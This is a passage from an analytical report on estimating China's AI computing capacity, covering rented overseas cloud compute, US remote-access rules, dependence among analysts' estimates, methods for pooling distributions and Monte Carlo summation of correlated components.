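| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 15,000 | Future access |

The six rows add up to about 165,000 H100e, but the reports describe less than 10,000 of that as operating. The Nscale row could be too low because "GB300" can refer to a module with two GPUs, in which case 6,000 of them would equal 30,000 H100e.

A contract's value is a poor guide to how many chips it covers unless we also know how long it lasts. Tencent's Japanese deal works out to $80,000 per chip, which is about $3 an hour over three years or $1.80 over five. Nscale's Chinese deals total about $3 billion. If its customers pay $2 to $4 per chip-hour for three to five years (placeholder figures), the deals cover 17,000 to 57,000 chips.

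These deals account for at most a quarter of King's 670,000, so most of her figure must come from other contracts. The largest is probably between ByteDance and Oracle. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) credits their relationship with making Johor the world's second-largest AI hub. According to one forecast, the two companies' biggest cluster in Southeast Asia could reach 250,000 B300-equivalents, or about 625,000 H100e.

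Data on buildings can't settle how much of that capacity was running for ByteDance. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* tracks one large campus in Johor from satellite images and company disclosures. It lists the owner of the chips as unknown and names no tenant, so the campus is evidence of capacity in Johor but not of Chinese contracts. Its estimated compute also changed quickly:

| Date | Estimated compute (H100e) |
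|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 34,000 |
| 22 January 2026 | 282,000 |
| 2 October 2026 | 584,000 |

Epoch estimates when the second group of buildings started running based on when they looked complete, so a count for the end of 2025 could be off by almost 250,000 H100e. The increase in October 2026 is a projection. Epoch saw unfinished buildings in April and allowed three months to complete them and three more to reach full capacity.

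### ChinaTalk's allowance for undiscovered compute

ChinaTalk estimates ranges for known clusters and then allows for rentals that nobody has reported:

rented compute = sum of known clusters × multiplier for undiscovered compute.

ChinaTalk's ranges are narrower for sites where the number of GPUs is confirmed, such as INF Tech's. For data centres outside Southeast Asia, ChinaTalk bases its ranges on tender documents and other reports.

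Multiplying King's 670,000 by about 1.53 gives ChinaTalk's median of 1.03 million. If the high end of the range for known compute is twice the low end, a multiplier with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.3 roughly reproduces ChinaTalk's published range. These are not ChinaTalk's own settings, but they illustrate what its range implies. A multiplier of 1.0 means that every rental is already known, while 2.3 means that reporters have missed 57% of the compute.

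Epoch's median estimate is that 75% of smuggling goes undetected. Rentals should be easier to find, since they were generally legal until November 2026 and the largest need buildings visible in satellite images. But the images don't show who the tenants are, and ChinaTalk considers Chinese access to neoclouds the least understood part of its estimate. It has heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking neoclouds for capacity, but doesn't know how many neoclouds agreed. An upper limit of 2.3 may therefore be too low.

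Applying one multiplier to every cluster also raises the estimate of unnoticed rentals whenever a well-known site turns out to be larger than thought. Suppose the known compute consists of 300,000 H100e in Johor and 370,000 elsewhere, and the multiplier is 1.5. The total is about 1 million. If Johor turns out to hold 500,000, the total rises by 300,000. Only 200,000 of that is in Johor. The other 100,000 represents additional unnoticed rentals, for which the larger Johor figure is little evidence. Multiplying only the smaller deals avoids this.

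To help set the multiplier, an analyst could take the rentals known in May 2026 and see how much other compute that was already running then came to light later. Only the part of Nscale's business that was operating in May would count. Audits would be better evidence. If auditors checked a random sample of neoclouds and found 40,000 H100e rented to Chinese customers, and the press had reported 25,000 of them, the multiplier for neoclouds would be 1.6.

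ChinaTalk also estimated China's compute from the workloads its AI companies run, and got about 2.8 million H100e. Subtracting the in-country total of 1.8 million leaves 1 million for rentals. But a 20% error in the workload estimate would change that remainder to 440,000 or 1.56 million, a range too wide to determine the multiplier.

### Rules and disclosures since August 2026

The US government also seems to have lacked a full map of these rentals. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that BIS's enforcement arm had begun listing the countries where Chinese firms use Nvidia chips remotely. In November, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that some Chinese companies were asking foreign data centres to reserve capacity before Washington tightened the rules. Such reservations increase contracted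 capacity before they increase use, and some may cover chips that are not yet running.

The remote-access rule of 19 November could produce much better data. Its threshold of about 750 H100s is low enough to cover every deal in the table above. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, and that existing providers above it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The licence applications would give BIS a list of large rentals, but outsiders would benefit only if BIS published totals. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. This would improve estimates of capacity but not identify customers.

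The rule may also make unlicensed rentals harder to find, because customers and providers now have a reason to hide them. A multiplier based on 2025 rentals could therefore be too low for 2027.

### When rented compute belongs in the total

The answer depends on what the total is for:

| Question | Rented compute to include |
|---|---|
| What could China use in a war with the United States? | None |
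| What would remain after a ban on chip sales alone? | All operating contracts |
| What would remain under the November 2026 rule? | Licensed, exempt and below-threshold rentals, plus any that evade the rule |
| What can Chinese companies use in ordinary commerce? | All operating contracts, plus hourly rentals |

In a war, the United States and its allies could quickly cut off China's access to foreign clouds, so a cautious analyst would use the in-country total. Chips that Chinese companies own abroad would also be at risk, since the host government could seize them or cut their power. But Chinese developers would keep any models they had already trained on rented chips and brought home.

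A ban on chip sales can increase renting. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, relays a Financial Times report of a steady shift to foreign data centres after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. Analysts modelling a new sales ban should therefore not assume that rentals stay constant.

The November 2026 rule has a less predictable effect. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users. Suppose 30% of ChinaTalk's 1.03 million H100e runs such systems, 10% is in rentals below the threshold, and the rest needs licences. If BIS grants all the licences, the full 1.03 million remains. If it refuses them all and every provider complies, about 410,000 remains, of which about 100,000 is available for other work such as language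 models. These shares are placeholders, but they show why the distribution of the estimate may have two peaks.

The rule might not last in its current form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access, but the Senate had not acted on it as of 12 November.

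For ordinary commercial use, rented chips should be counted at full capacity. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That objection looks weak, since most traffic during training passes between chips in the same data centre. Jacobs also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train language models in Singapore and Malaysia. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle. When comparing China with the United States, the analyst should subtract these chips from the American total if American companies own them, or both countries' totals will include the same compute.

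## When do several analysts' estimates count as more than one?

Published figures for China's compute often agree. ChinaTalk put Huawei's output for 2024 and 2025 at about 700,000 H100e, as did You and colleagues. For smuggling in 2024, Grunewald and Fist estimated about 140,000 chips and Epoch AI about 169,000. But many of these analysts used each other's numbers, so their agreement is a weaker reason to narrow the range than agreement between separate estimates would be. Two estimates that rely on the same source will both be wrong if that source is wrong.

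### Who took which number from whom

A source lineage records which earlier estimates and reports went into each estimate. For the main Chinese figures, it looks like this:

| Estimate | Taken from other analysts | Other main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, smuggling in 2024 | Nothing from the others in this table | Reports from six news outlets, a search of three online marketplaces |
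| ChinaTalk, smuggling | Grunewald and Fist's total for 2024, and the design of their simulation for 2025 | Financial Times report, Supermicro indictment |
| Epoch AI, resale model | Grunewald and Fist's ranges for vendors and sales | Press reports on vendors and orders |
| Epoch AI, diversion model | Nothing from the others in this table | Indictments, Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed |
| You and colleagues, Huawei | Mainly SemiAnalysis for the 910C, several analysts for the 910B | Published chip specifications |
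| ChinaTalk, Huawei and legal imports | Epoch AI's chip data | Little |
| King, ceiling on rentals | Epoch AI's chip data | Data centres that serve American developers |

The two publications agree on Huawei only because ChinaTalk uses the same chip counts as You and colleagues, whose best estimates for 2024 and 2025 add up to 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Most of the 910C count comes from SemiAnalysis, the only firm with a figure for 2024. The 910C accounts for 71% of ChinaTalk's Huawei compute, so about half a million H100e in both publications depends on one firm's judgment. If Bernstein's lower count for 2025 is right, both totals are about 140,000 H100e too high.

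Shared origins are harder to trace further back. The Chinese news site 36Kr reported that about 400,000 910B chips were produced in 2024, SemiAnalysis and Bernstein both said 450,000, and the Financial Times said 200,000. You et al. treat the Financial Times as the outlier, which is reasonable if the other three made separate counts. But SemiAnalysis and Bernstein may have the same number because one repeated the other or both spoke to the same supplier. In that case, only two independent counts disagree with the Financial Times.

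Copying is easier to spot when numbers aren't rounded. ChinaTalk puts Chinese purchases of the H20 at 1,495,352 and says that its figures for legal imports reflect Epoch's data. The earlier figure of 1.46 million H20s was calculated from the assumptions of You and colleagues, who produce Epoch's data. Comparing the two figures therefore checks the arithmetic but doesn't independently confirm the sales.

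Numbers can also change when analysts reuse them. ChinaTalk took Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and counted it as 140,000 H100e, assuming that smugglers mostly brought in H100s and H200s. Grunewald and Fist had assumed that about a third were A100s, and Epoch AI converts their estimate to 103,000 H100e. ChinaTalk also used their wide interval. The top of its range for all smuggling, 1.345 million H100e, adds the top of their range for 2024, 780,000, to 565,000 from its own simulation for 2025.

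Epoch AI considers its smuggling estimates fairly close to the earlier ones, "especially on chip count". Its median of 466,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 combined is 23% higher than the 378,000 it gets by adding Grunewald and Fist's distribution for 2024 to ChinaTalk's for 2025. In H100e, its median is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's, largely because it assumed a larger share of powerful chips. The estimates agree more closely on chip count, for which Epoch reused earlier ranges, than on compute, for which it made its own assumption about the chip mix. Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst also gave Epoch feedback on its report, which is good practice but makes the teams less independent.

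The estimates of rented compute are less closely linked. ChinaTalk's figure is about 1 million H100e, which King describes as similar to her own 670,000. ChinaTalk published first and didn't use her number, and she built hers from reported deals. But ChinaTalk also relied partly on published reports, so both estimates presumably include some of the same deals.

### What are correlated estimates worth?

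Suppose n analysts estimate the same quantity, and each estimate has an error with variance s². Averaging the estimates gives n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r × s², all divided by n², where r is the correlation between any two errors. So

variance of the average = (s² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of k independent estimates has a variance of s² ÷ k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be just as informative:

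k = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

This result comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). As n grows, k approaches 1 ÷ r but never exceeds it.

| Number of estimates | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

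The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of k, the effective number of independent estimates. Three independent estimates of equal quality would justify an interval 42% narrower than any one estimate's. If the three had a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the interval should be only 7% narrower. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) write in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that, by this formula, an additional correlated expert contributes "usually very little".

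Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, had already found that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. The table shows a similar sensitivity, with ten estimates counting as 3.57 independent ones if r is 0.2 and 1.82 if r is 0.5. Few people could confidently tell those two correlations apart.

Experts' estimates are often highly correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models the sources of these correlations and collects measurements from earlier research. In one study, thirteen managers and sales staff at Time magazine forecast its annual advertising from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. By the formula, the thirteen were worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine,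 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

These values may overstate r, the correlation between errors, because two perfect forecasters would always agree without sharing any errors. Still, the situation at Time resembles that of analysts who all read the same dozen news stories about chip smuggling.

### Judging the correlation from a lineage

Forecasters with a track record can estimate r from their past errors, but that isn't possible here because nobody knows the true number of smuggled chips for any year. According to *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*, estimating correlations from a small sample of past errors also introduces new errors, which may be why simple methods that assume independence often do well.

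The lineage provides another way to judge r. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert's opinion is a weighted sum of pieces of information plus some random noise. The correlation rises when experts weight the information similarly and when the pieces of information are themselves correlated, and it falls when there is more noise. If the inputs are independent and two estimates are equally uncertain, the correlation between their errors is

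r = variance from shared inputs ÷ total variance.

When an estimate multiplies its inputs, the analyst should use the variances of their logarithms, because those add. The vendor model of smuggling multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150) by the chips each one sells in a year (204 to 12,000). The log variance is about 0.17 for the number of vendors and 1.08 for sales, for a total of 1.25. Suppose another team adopts the vendor range but finds its own, equally uncertain evidence on sales. Then r is 0.17 ÷ 1.25, or about 0.14. If the team instead adopts the sales range and counts the vendors itself, r is about 0.86. The teams share one of two inputs in both cases, so counting shared inputs is a poor way to judge dependence.

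Another test is to remove one source and see how far each estimate moves. Without the Supermicro case, Epoch's diversion estimate at a detection rate of 25% would fall from about 600,000 H100e to about 270,000. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 would fall from 312,000 to 240,000, its value before the indictment. Both estimates therefore depend on the same case, although Epoch's depends on it much more. The resale model wouldn't change, because it doesn't use the indictment.

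An analyst should remove copies before using the formula. There are three published figures for smuggling in 2024, from Grunewald and Fist, ChinaTalk, and Epoch. ChinaTalk's is a copy of Grunewald and Fist's, so two remain. If the correlation between them is 0.5 (a placeholder), they count as 1.33 independent estimates. Averaging all three would give Grunewald and Fist's figure two-thirds of the weight.

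People can improve somewhat at judging correlations. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, found in experiments that experience with the quantities and averaging the answers from several assessment methods both helped. Where a single value of r is hard to defend, the analyst can use a range. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, shows that sometimes an analyst can only put bounds on how many independent experts a group is worth. For example, three estimates with r between 0.3 and 0.7 are worth between 1.25 and 1.9 independent ones.

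### Four ways to pool two distributions

Once the copies are gone, there are four common ways to combine two distributions into one.

A mixture draws from one estimate in some rounds of the simulation and from the other in the rest. With equal weights, this is like tossing a coin each round to decide which analyst to believe. It requires no assumption about how the errors are correlated. It keeps all the disagreement between the estimates, so it is usually the widest of the four.

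Averaging draws means sampling one value from each estimate in every round and taking the mean of the two. If the draws are independent, a high value from one estimate is often averaged with a low value from the other, so the combined distribution is narrower. This treats the two estimates as independent measurements whose errors partly cancel.

Quantile averaging averages the two medians, the two 5th percentiles and so on. This is equivalent to averaging draws always taken from the same percentile of both distributions, so it corresponds to perfect correlation. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) compares this method with the mixture, which it calls averaging probabilities. The two methods give the same mean, but the quantile average always has the lower variance. It also did better on professional forecasts of GDP growth and inflation.

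Multiplying two analysts' probability densities gives each possible value a weight proportional to their product, so a value has to be plausible under both estimates to get much weight. *Combining Expert Judgments* derives a multiplicative rule from Bayesian reasoning, in which each expert's opinion is evidence that updates the decision maker's prior. Simply multiplying the densities assumes that the analysts' errors are independent. If both analysts relied on the same evidence, multiplying counts that evidence twice.

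Pooling an estimate with a copy of itself adds no information, so it shouldn't change the result. Mixtures and quantile averages leave the estimate unchanged. Multiplying the two distributions would narrow Grunewald and Fist's interval of about 17,500 to 780,000 chips to roughly 31,000 to 450,000. Averaging independent draws also narrows it.

The rules differ most when the estimates conflict. SemiAnalysis's and Bernstein's counts of Huawei chips for 2025 come to 555,000 and 390,000 H100e. Suppose that each has a 90% interval of plus or minus 10% (a placeholder) and follows a bell curve:

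| Rule | 90% interval (H100e) | Chance that the truth is between 429,000 and 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 360,000 to 600,000 | 5% |
| Averaging of quantiles | 425,000 to 520,000 | 76% |
| Averaging of independent draws | 440,000 to 505,000 | 89% |
| Multiplication | 415,000 to 475,000 | 79% |

The last column covers the gap between the two intervals. Each analyst would give the gap only about a 5% chance of containing the true count. The mixture also gives it about 5%, while the other three rules put most of the probability there. A compromise could still be right if both analysts were overconfident and each made some mistakes. But if they disagree because one of them misread Huawei's shift to the 910C, the true count is probably near one of their two estimates, and the mixture is the better choice.

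### Epoch AI's two smuggling models

Epoch AI's diversion model gives a median of 530,000 H100e (90% interval: 180,000 to 1.6 million), and its resale model gives 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million). Epoch combines them into a median of 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million). It describes the combination as a weighted blend, with more weight on diversion, and says it averaged the draws.

The following recalculation fits a lognormal distribution to each model's median and interval, then combines the two distributions with equal weights. It uses the published figures, not Epoch's simulation.

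| Rule | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging of independent draws | 680,000 | 300,000 to 1.6 million |
| Mixture | 610,000 | 195,000 to 1.9 million |
| Averaging of quantiles | 615,000 | 200,000 to 1.9 million |
| Multiplication, on a log scale | 605,000 | 275,000 to 1.3 million |

The first row nearly reproduces the published interval, and putting 60% of the weight on the diversion model lowers the row's median to about 660,000. A mixture with the same weight would have an interval of about 190,000 to 1.9 million. So the published range depends on averaging draws that are independent or nearly independent. Epoch AI acknowledges that this method narrows the interval. The top of the combined range is 5.5 times the bottom, compared with 9 times for the diversion model and 10 times for the resale model.

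Averaging independent draws also raises the median. Both distributions have long right tails, so their means (about 660,000 and 890,000) are well above their medians. Averaging moves the median towards the midpoint of the two means, about 780,000, because a very high draw from either model raises the average much more than a very low draw can lower it. Epoch also mentions this effect. With equal weights, the effect accounts for the difference between 680,000 and the mixture's 610,000, so that increase isn't evidence of more smuggling.

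Epoch has a reasonable case for treating the models as separate estimates of the same quantity, because the models' most important evidence is different. The diversion model relies heavily on the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, neither of which is an input to the resale model.

The known overlap between their sources creates only a weak correlation between the two estimates, because an error in the shared cases would change one estimate much more than the other. The five cases that appear in both tables make up only 6% of the chips on the diversion list. They matter more to the resale estimate, because large orders by two of these sellers helped persuade Grunewald and Fist to raise the top of their range for sales. If those sellers exaggerated to reporters, the resale estimate could be far too high, but the diversion estimate would barely change.

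The two models can also safely cover the same servers from opposite ends of the smuggling chain. If Gate of the Era sold servers from the Supermicro scheme, both models should include them, since each estimates all smuggling. Adding the two estimates would count those servers twice, but pooling them doesn't.

The shared judgments matter more because they affect each model's most uncertain input, which is the detection rate in the diversion model and the sales per vendor in the resale model. The same team chose both ranges, and both involve guessing about trade that nobody has seen. If the team underestimates how well smugglers hide, both estimates are too low. Epoch also doesn't say whether it settled on a detection rate before it saw the resale result. A median detection rate of 21% instead of 25% would have raised the diversion median to about 630,000 H100e, so a small adjustment is enough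 to bring the models into closer agreement.

Both models may also share an error in the conversion to H100e. Epoch AI assumes that Blackwells were about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. If they were only 30%, and both models use a similar mix, both overstate that year's compute by about a fifth.

*Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* gives some further reason for caution. It found that adding experts generally improves accuracy much more than adding methods, and Epoch's estimates come from one team using two methods. However, the experts in that research were assessing correlations, which is a different task from counting chips.

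The analyst can build this dependence into the averaging. In each round, draw two independent standard normal values, z1 and e, and calculate

z2 = r × z1 + √(1 − r²) × e.

Then use z1 for the diversion model and z2 for the resale model. Each draw is the model's median multiplied by the exponential of its log-scale standard deviation (0.66 for diversion, 0.70 for resale) times z1 or z2. With equal weights, the results are:

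| r | Equivalent number of estimates | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 680,000 | 300,000 to 1.6 million |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 650,000 | 245,000 to 1.7 million |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 630,000 | 215,000 to 1.8 million |
| 1 | 1 | 615,000 | 200,000 to 1.9 million |

A correlation of around 0.5 is a reasonable guess, though we can't determine it precisely from the lineage. Zero seems too low given the shared judgments, and 0.8 seems too high given how different the main documents are. An analyst who doesn't want to defend any value can use the mixture, which gives a somewhat wider interval. If the simulation covers both 2024 and 2025, the analyst should then use a single coin toss to choose the model for both years, because switching models between years would let their errors cancel again.

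The choice has little effect on the median but matters for claims about the low end, such as Epoch's claim that the total is almost certainly above 300,000 H100e. In these recalculations, the chance of a true total below 300,000 is about 5% with independent draws, 10% with a correlation of 0.5, and 15% with the mixture.

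## How should the components be added when their errors are linked?

Legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented cloud compute are separate quantities, so their estimates should be added rather than pooled like several estimates of one quantity. Their errors can reinforce each other or cancel out. Either way, the mean of the total equals the sum of the means, but medians and other percentiles generally don't add up this way.

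Suppose each of two components has a 60% chance of being 100,000 H100e and a 40% chance of being 400,000. Each then has a median of 100,000 and a mean of 220,000. Their total depends on how they are linked:

| Total | Chance if independent | Chance if always high or low together |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 36% | 60% |
| 500,000 | 48% | 0% |
| 800,000 | 16% | 40% |
| **Mean** | 440,000 | 440,000 |
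| **Median** | 500,000 | 200,000 |

The two medians add up to 200,000, which is the median of the total only in the last column. Similarly, adding the ends of the components' intervals gives the ends of the total's interval only in that column. If four components are independent, the chance that all four are below their 5th percentiles is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. The total could fall below the sum of those percentiles in other ways, for instance if one component were extremely low and the others only moderately low, but the overall chance is still much less than 5%.

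### ChinaTalk's total, recalculated

ChinaTalk's published range for the total, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, matches the sums of the four components' lower ends (1.75 million) and upper ends to within rounding. ChinaTalk doesn't say how it formed that range, but it is a 90% interval only if the other three components are at their 95th percentiles whenever smuggling is at its 95th percentile.

To see what other assumptions would give, we need a full distribution for each component. The published medians are not in the middle of their intervals, even on a log scale, so the recalculation here uses a lognormal distribution with a different spread on each side of the median:

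component = median × exp(σ × z),

where z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. If z is negative, σ is ln(median ÷ lower end) ÷ 1.645. If z is positive, σ is ln(upper end ÷ median) ÷ 1.645. The 1.645 is there because a standard normal value has a 5% chance of being above it. This choice reproduces all three published numbers for each component, including domestic production, which has its longer tail on the left.

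| Component | Median (H100e) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 470,000 | 54,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 577,000 | 408,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 862,000 | 167,000 |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 1.09 million | 379,000 |
| Sum of column | 2.84 million | 3.00 million | |

If the four errors are independent, the total has a median of about 2.9 million and a 90% interval of about 2.2 to 4.1 million. The fitting method makes little difference, since ordinary lognormals fitted to the interval ends, ignoring the published medians, give 2.2 to 4.0 million. The assumption about dependence matters much more, since the interval under independence is about 40% narrower than the published range. If the errors are independent, the published range would have about a 99% chance of containing the total.

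ChinaTalk's smuggling row contains the same assumption between years, because each end of its range is the sum of the corresponding ends for 2024 and 2025. If the errors in the two years were independent, the range would be about 250,000 to 1.15 million, compared with the published 194,000 to 1.3 million. The wider range is defensible here because ChinaTalk based its 2025 simulation on the design of the 2024 one. But analysts have to choose how to treat the link between errors each time they add estimates, whether for years, companies or components.

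### Which links matter

The variance of a sum shows how much each link contributes:

variance of total = sum of all sᵢ² + 2 × sum over all pairs of (rᵢⱼ × sᵢ × sⱼ),

where sᵢ is the standard deviation of component i and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors in components i and j. The second part contains the covariance terms. It disappears if every correlation is zero.

With ChinaTalk's components and no correlation, the standard deviation of the total is 584,000 H100e. Smuggled chips account for 49% of the variance, remote access for 42%, domestic production for 8% and legal imports for 1%. Changing one correlation at a time gives:

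| Pair | Correlation | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 584,000 |
| Legal imports and domestic production | 0.5 | 591,000 |
| Smuggled chips and remote access | 0.5 | 704,000 |
| Smuggled chips and remote access | −0.5 | 431,000 |

Almost any correlation between legal imports and domestic production would give about the same result. An analyst with limited time should spend most of it on one of the six pairs of components, smuggling and remote access.

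### What makes the errors move together or apart?

Errors in the component estimates become correlated if the analyst has misjudged something that affects several components. Growth that raises several components together doesn't by itself correlate the errors. For example, the rapid growth of China's AI industry raised legal purchases, smuggling and renting, but an analyst with good data on each component has already included that growth in the estimates.

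| What the analyst might get wrong | Effect on the errors |
|---|---|
| How much compute Chinese companies wanted | All four components too low or too high together |
| How much hidden activity there is | Smuggled chips and remote access move together |
| What share of recent chips are Blackwells | Smuggled chips and remote access move together |
| How strictly a ban on legal sales worked | Legal imports move against smuggled chips |
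| Where Nvidia's output went | Legal imports, smuggled chips and remote access move against one another |

Misjudging demand probably adds the most error to the estimates of smuggled and rented compute, the two components with the least direct evidence. If Chinese companies wanted more compute than analysts think, they had reason to smuggle and rent more, and few records would show it. Misjudging demand adds little error to the estimate of legal sales, because Nvidia's accounts would still show how much it sold.

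The conversion to H100e is another shared input, although it doesn't link all four components equally. ChinaTalk attributes much of the range for domestic production to uncertain conversion factors, especially for Huawei's chips, but an error in those factors doesn't affect the Nvidia components. Nvidia's chip ratings are public, so the main risk for those components is misjudging how many of the chips were Blackwells, which would shift the estimates for smuggled chips and remote access in the same direction.

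A ban on legal sales works in the opposite direction. Both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI argue that the 2025 restriction on the H20 gave Chinese buyers more reason to smuggle. For a stock at the end of 2025, this creates only a weak negative correlation between legal and smuggled compute, because the restriction's start date is known and legal sales are fairly well documented. The correlation matters much more in a forecast, because future policy is unknown.

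In a forecast with placeholder numbers, there is a 70% chance that Washington and Beijing allow sales, in which case China legally imports 600,000 H100e and smugglers bring in 100,000. Otherwise, legal imports are 25,000 and smuggling is 300,000. The total is either 700,000 or 325,000, with a standard deviation of 172,000. An analyst who sampled legal imports and smuggling independently would sometimes combine the two high values, for a total of 900,000, or the two low values, for a total of 125,000. Neither combination can happen in this forecast, but including them would raise the standard deviation to 279,000.

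Nvidia's limited output also creates a negative correlation, since a chip in Shanghai can't be in Malaysia. How strong it is depends on how much of the output the two components make up. Suppose the only uncertainty is how a fixed stock was divided among many destinations, and the shares follow a Dirichlet distribution (the standard choice for random shares that must add up to 1). The correlation between two shares p and q is then

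r = −√(p × q ÷ ((1 − p) × (1 − q))).

ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips is about 2.3% of a world stock of 20 million H100e, and its estimate of remote access is about 5.1%. The correlation between them is only −0.04, because an extra smuggled chip most likely came from somewhere other than the Chinese-rented clouds. If all the chips went to one of two places, as in the simple model of Megaspeed's imports, the shares p and q add to 1 and the correlation is −1. So it's best to account for the fixed total in cases where it links the estimates strongly, by moving chips between cells of the ledger, and to ignore it for the world as a whole.

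For the end of 2025, the positive links seem stronger than the negative ones, especially between smuggled chips and remote access. Both components rely on ChinaTalk's guesses about undetected compute. A correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 between the two seems reasonable, though this range is a judgment not based on data.

### The simulation, step by step

A shared factor is a simple way to put these links into a Monte Carlo simulation. It links components the way Epoch AI's shared shock links the periods within 2025. Each component has a loading, a number between −1 and 1 that sets how strongly the factor affects it. The correlation between two components' z values is the product of their loadings. If smuggled chips and remote access each have a loading of 0.7, the correlation is 0.49.

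1. Choose a date and a definition of the total, and sort the estimates into components that fit them.
2. Fit a distribution to each component. With a median and a 90% interval, calculate the two values of σ as above.
3. Choose a loading a for each component and write down the reason for it.
4. Start a round by drawing everything that the components share. Draw the factor F from a standard normal distribution. If the total depends on a policy decision, draw that decision too, and use the distributions that go with it.
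5. For each component, draw a separate standard normal value e and calculate z = a × F + √(1 − a²) × e.
6. Convert each z into an amount of compute with the formula component = median × exp(σ × z).
7. Draw the overlap between components and subtract it.
8. Add the components. Store the in-country total and the access total from the same round.
9. Repeat steps 4 to 8 at least 200,000 times, sort the stored totals, and read off the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles.

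For example, with loadings of 0.7 for smuggled chips and remote access and 0.3 for legal imports and domestic production, one round of the simulation might draw F = 1, meaning hidden activity is higher than expected. It then draws e as −0.5 for legal imports, 0.2 for smuggled chips, −1 for domestic production and 0.6 for remote access. For smuggled chips, z is 0.7 × 1 + 0.714 × 0.2 = 0.84, and σ on the upper side is 0.66, so the amount is 452,000 × exp(0.66 × 0.84), or about 790,000 H100e. Legal imports come to about 450,000, domestic production to about 750,000 and remote access to about 1.51 million, so the sum is 3.5 million. If the overlap in this round is a tenth of the smuggled chips, subtracting it leaves an access total of 3.42 million.

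Step 4 has to come before step 5. An analyst who drew F separately for each component would get independent components again, and the mistake would not be visible in the output. The analyst can check for this by calculating the correlation between the stored z values for smuggled chips and remote access, which should be close to 0.49 in this example.

The next table shows the access total when every pair of components has the same correlation. It does not subtract the overlap, which would lower every figure by roughly 60,000 H100e if ChinaTalk's rows overlap as much as in the earlier example.

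| Correlation between every pair | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 million | 2.2 to 4.1 million |
| 0.3 | 2.9 million | 2.1 to 4.3 million |
| 0.5 | 2.9 million | 2.0 to 4.5 million |
| 1 | 2.8 million | 1.75 to 4.8 million |

The loadings in the worked round give nearly the same interval as a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, because the link between smuggled chips and remote access accounts for most of the effect. The median hardly changes from row to row. The in-country total, which excludes remote access, has a median of about 1.8 million in every row. Its 90% interval is 1.4 to 2.7 million if the errors are independent and 1.15 to 3.0 million if they always move together.

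A single factor can't represent every cause in the table. A ban on legal sales needs a second factor, with a negative loading for legal imports and a positive one for smuggled chips. With several factors, the squares of each component's loadings must add up to no more than 1, and the number multiplying e becomes the square root of 1 minus that sum. Two or three factors with clear meanings are easier to defend than six separate correlations. They also avoid impossible sets of correlations, which an analyst can easily choose when guessing all six. For example, A and C can't move in opposite directions if both move closely with B.

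### Copulas

The formula in step 6 works only for lognormal components, but a copula can join distributions of any shape. Puccetti and Wang (2015), in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*, define a copula as a joint distribution of several variables that are each uniform between 0 and 1. These variables can serve as percentiles. If a copula for two components returns 0.93 and 0.81 in one round, the simulation takes the 93rd percentile of smuggled chips and the 81st percentile of remote access.

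The method rests on Sklar's theorem, which the mathematician Abe Sklar announced in 1959. For any joint distribution F of components with individual distributions F₁ to Fₙ, there is a copula C such that

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)).

An analyst can therefore set each component's range first, then choose how the components depend on each other without changing those ranges. The theorem doesn't help with that choice. As Puccetti and Wang point out, infinitely many joint distributions usually fit the same individual distributions.

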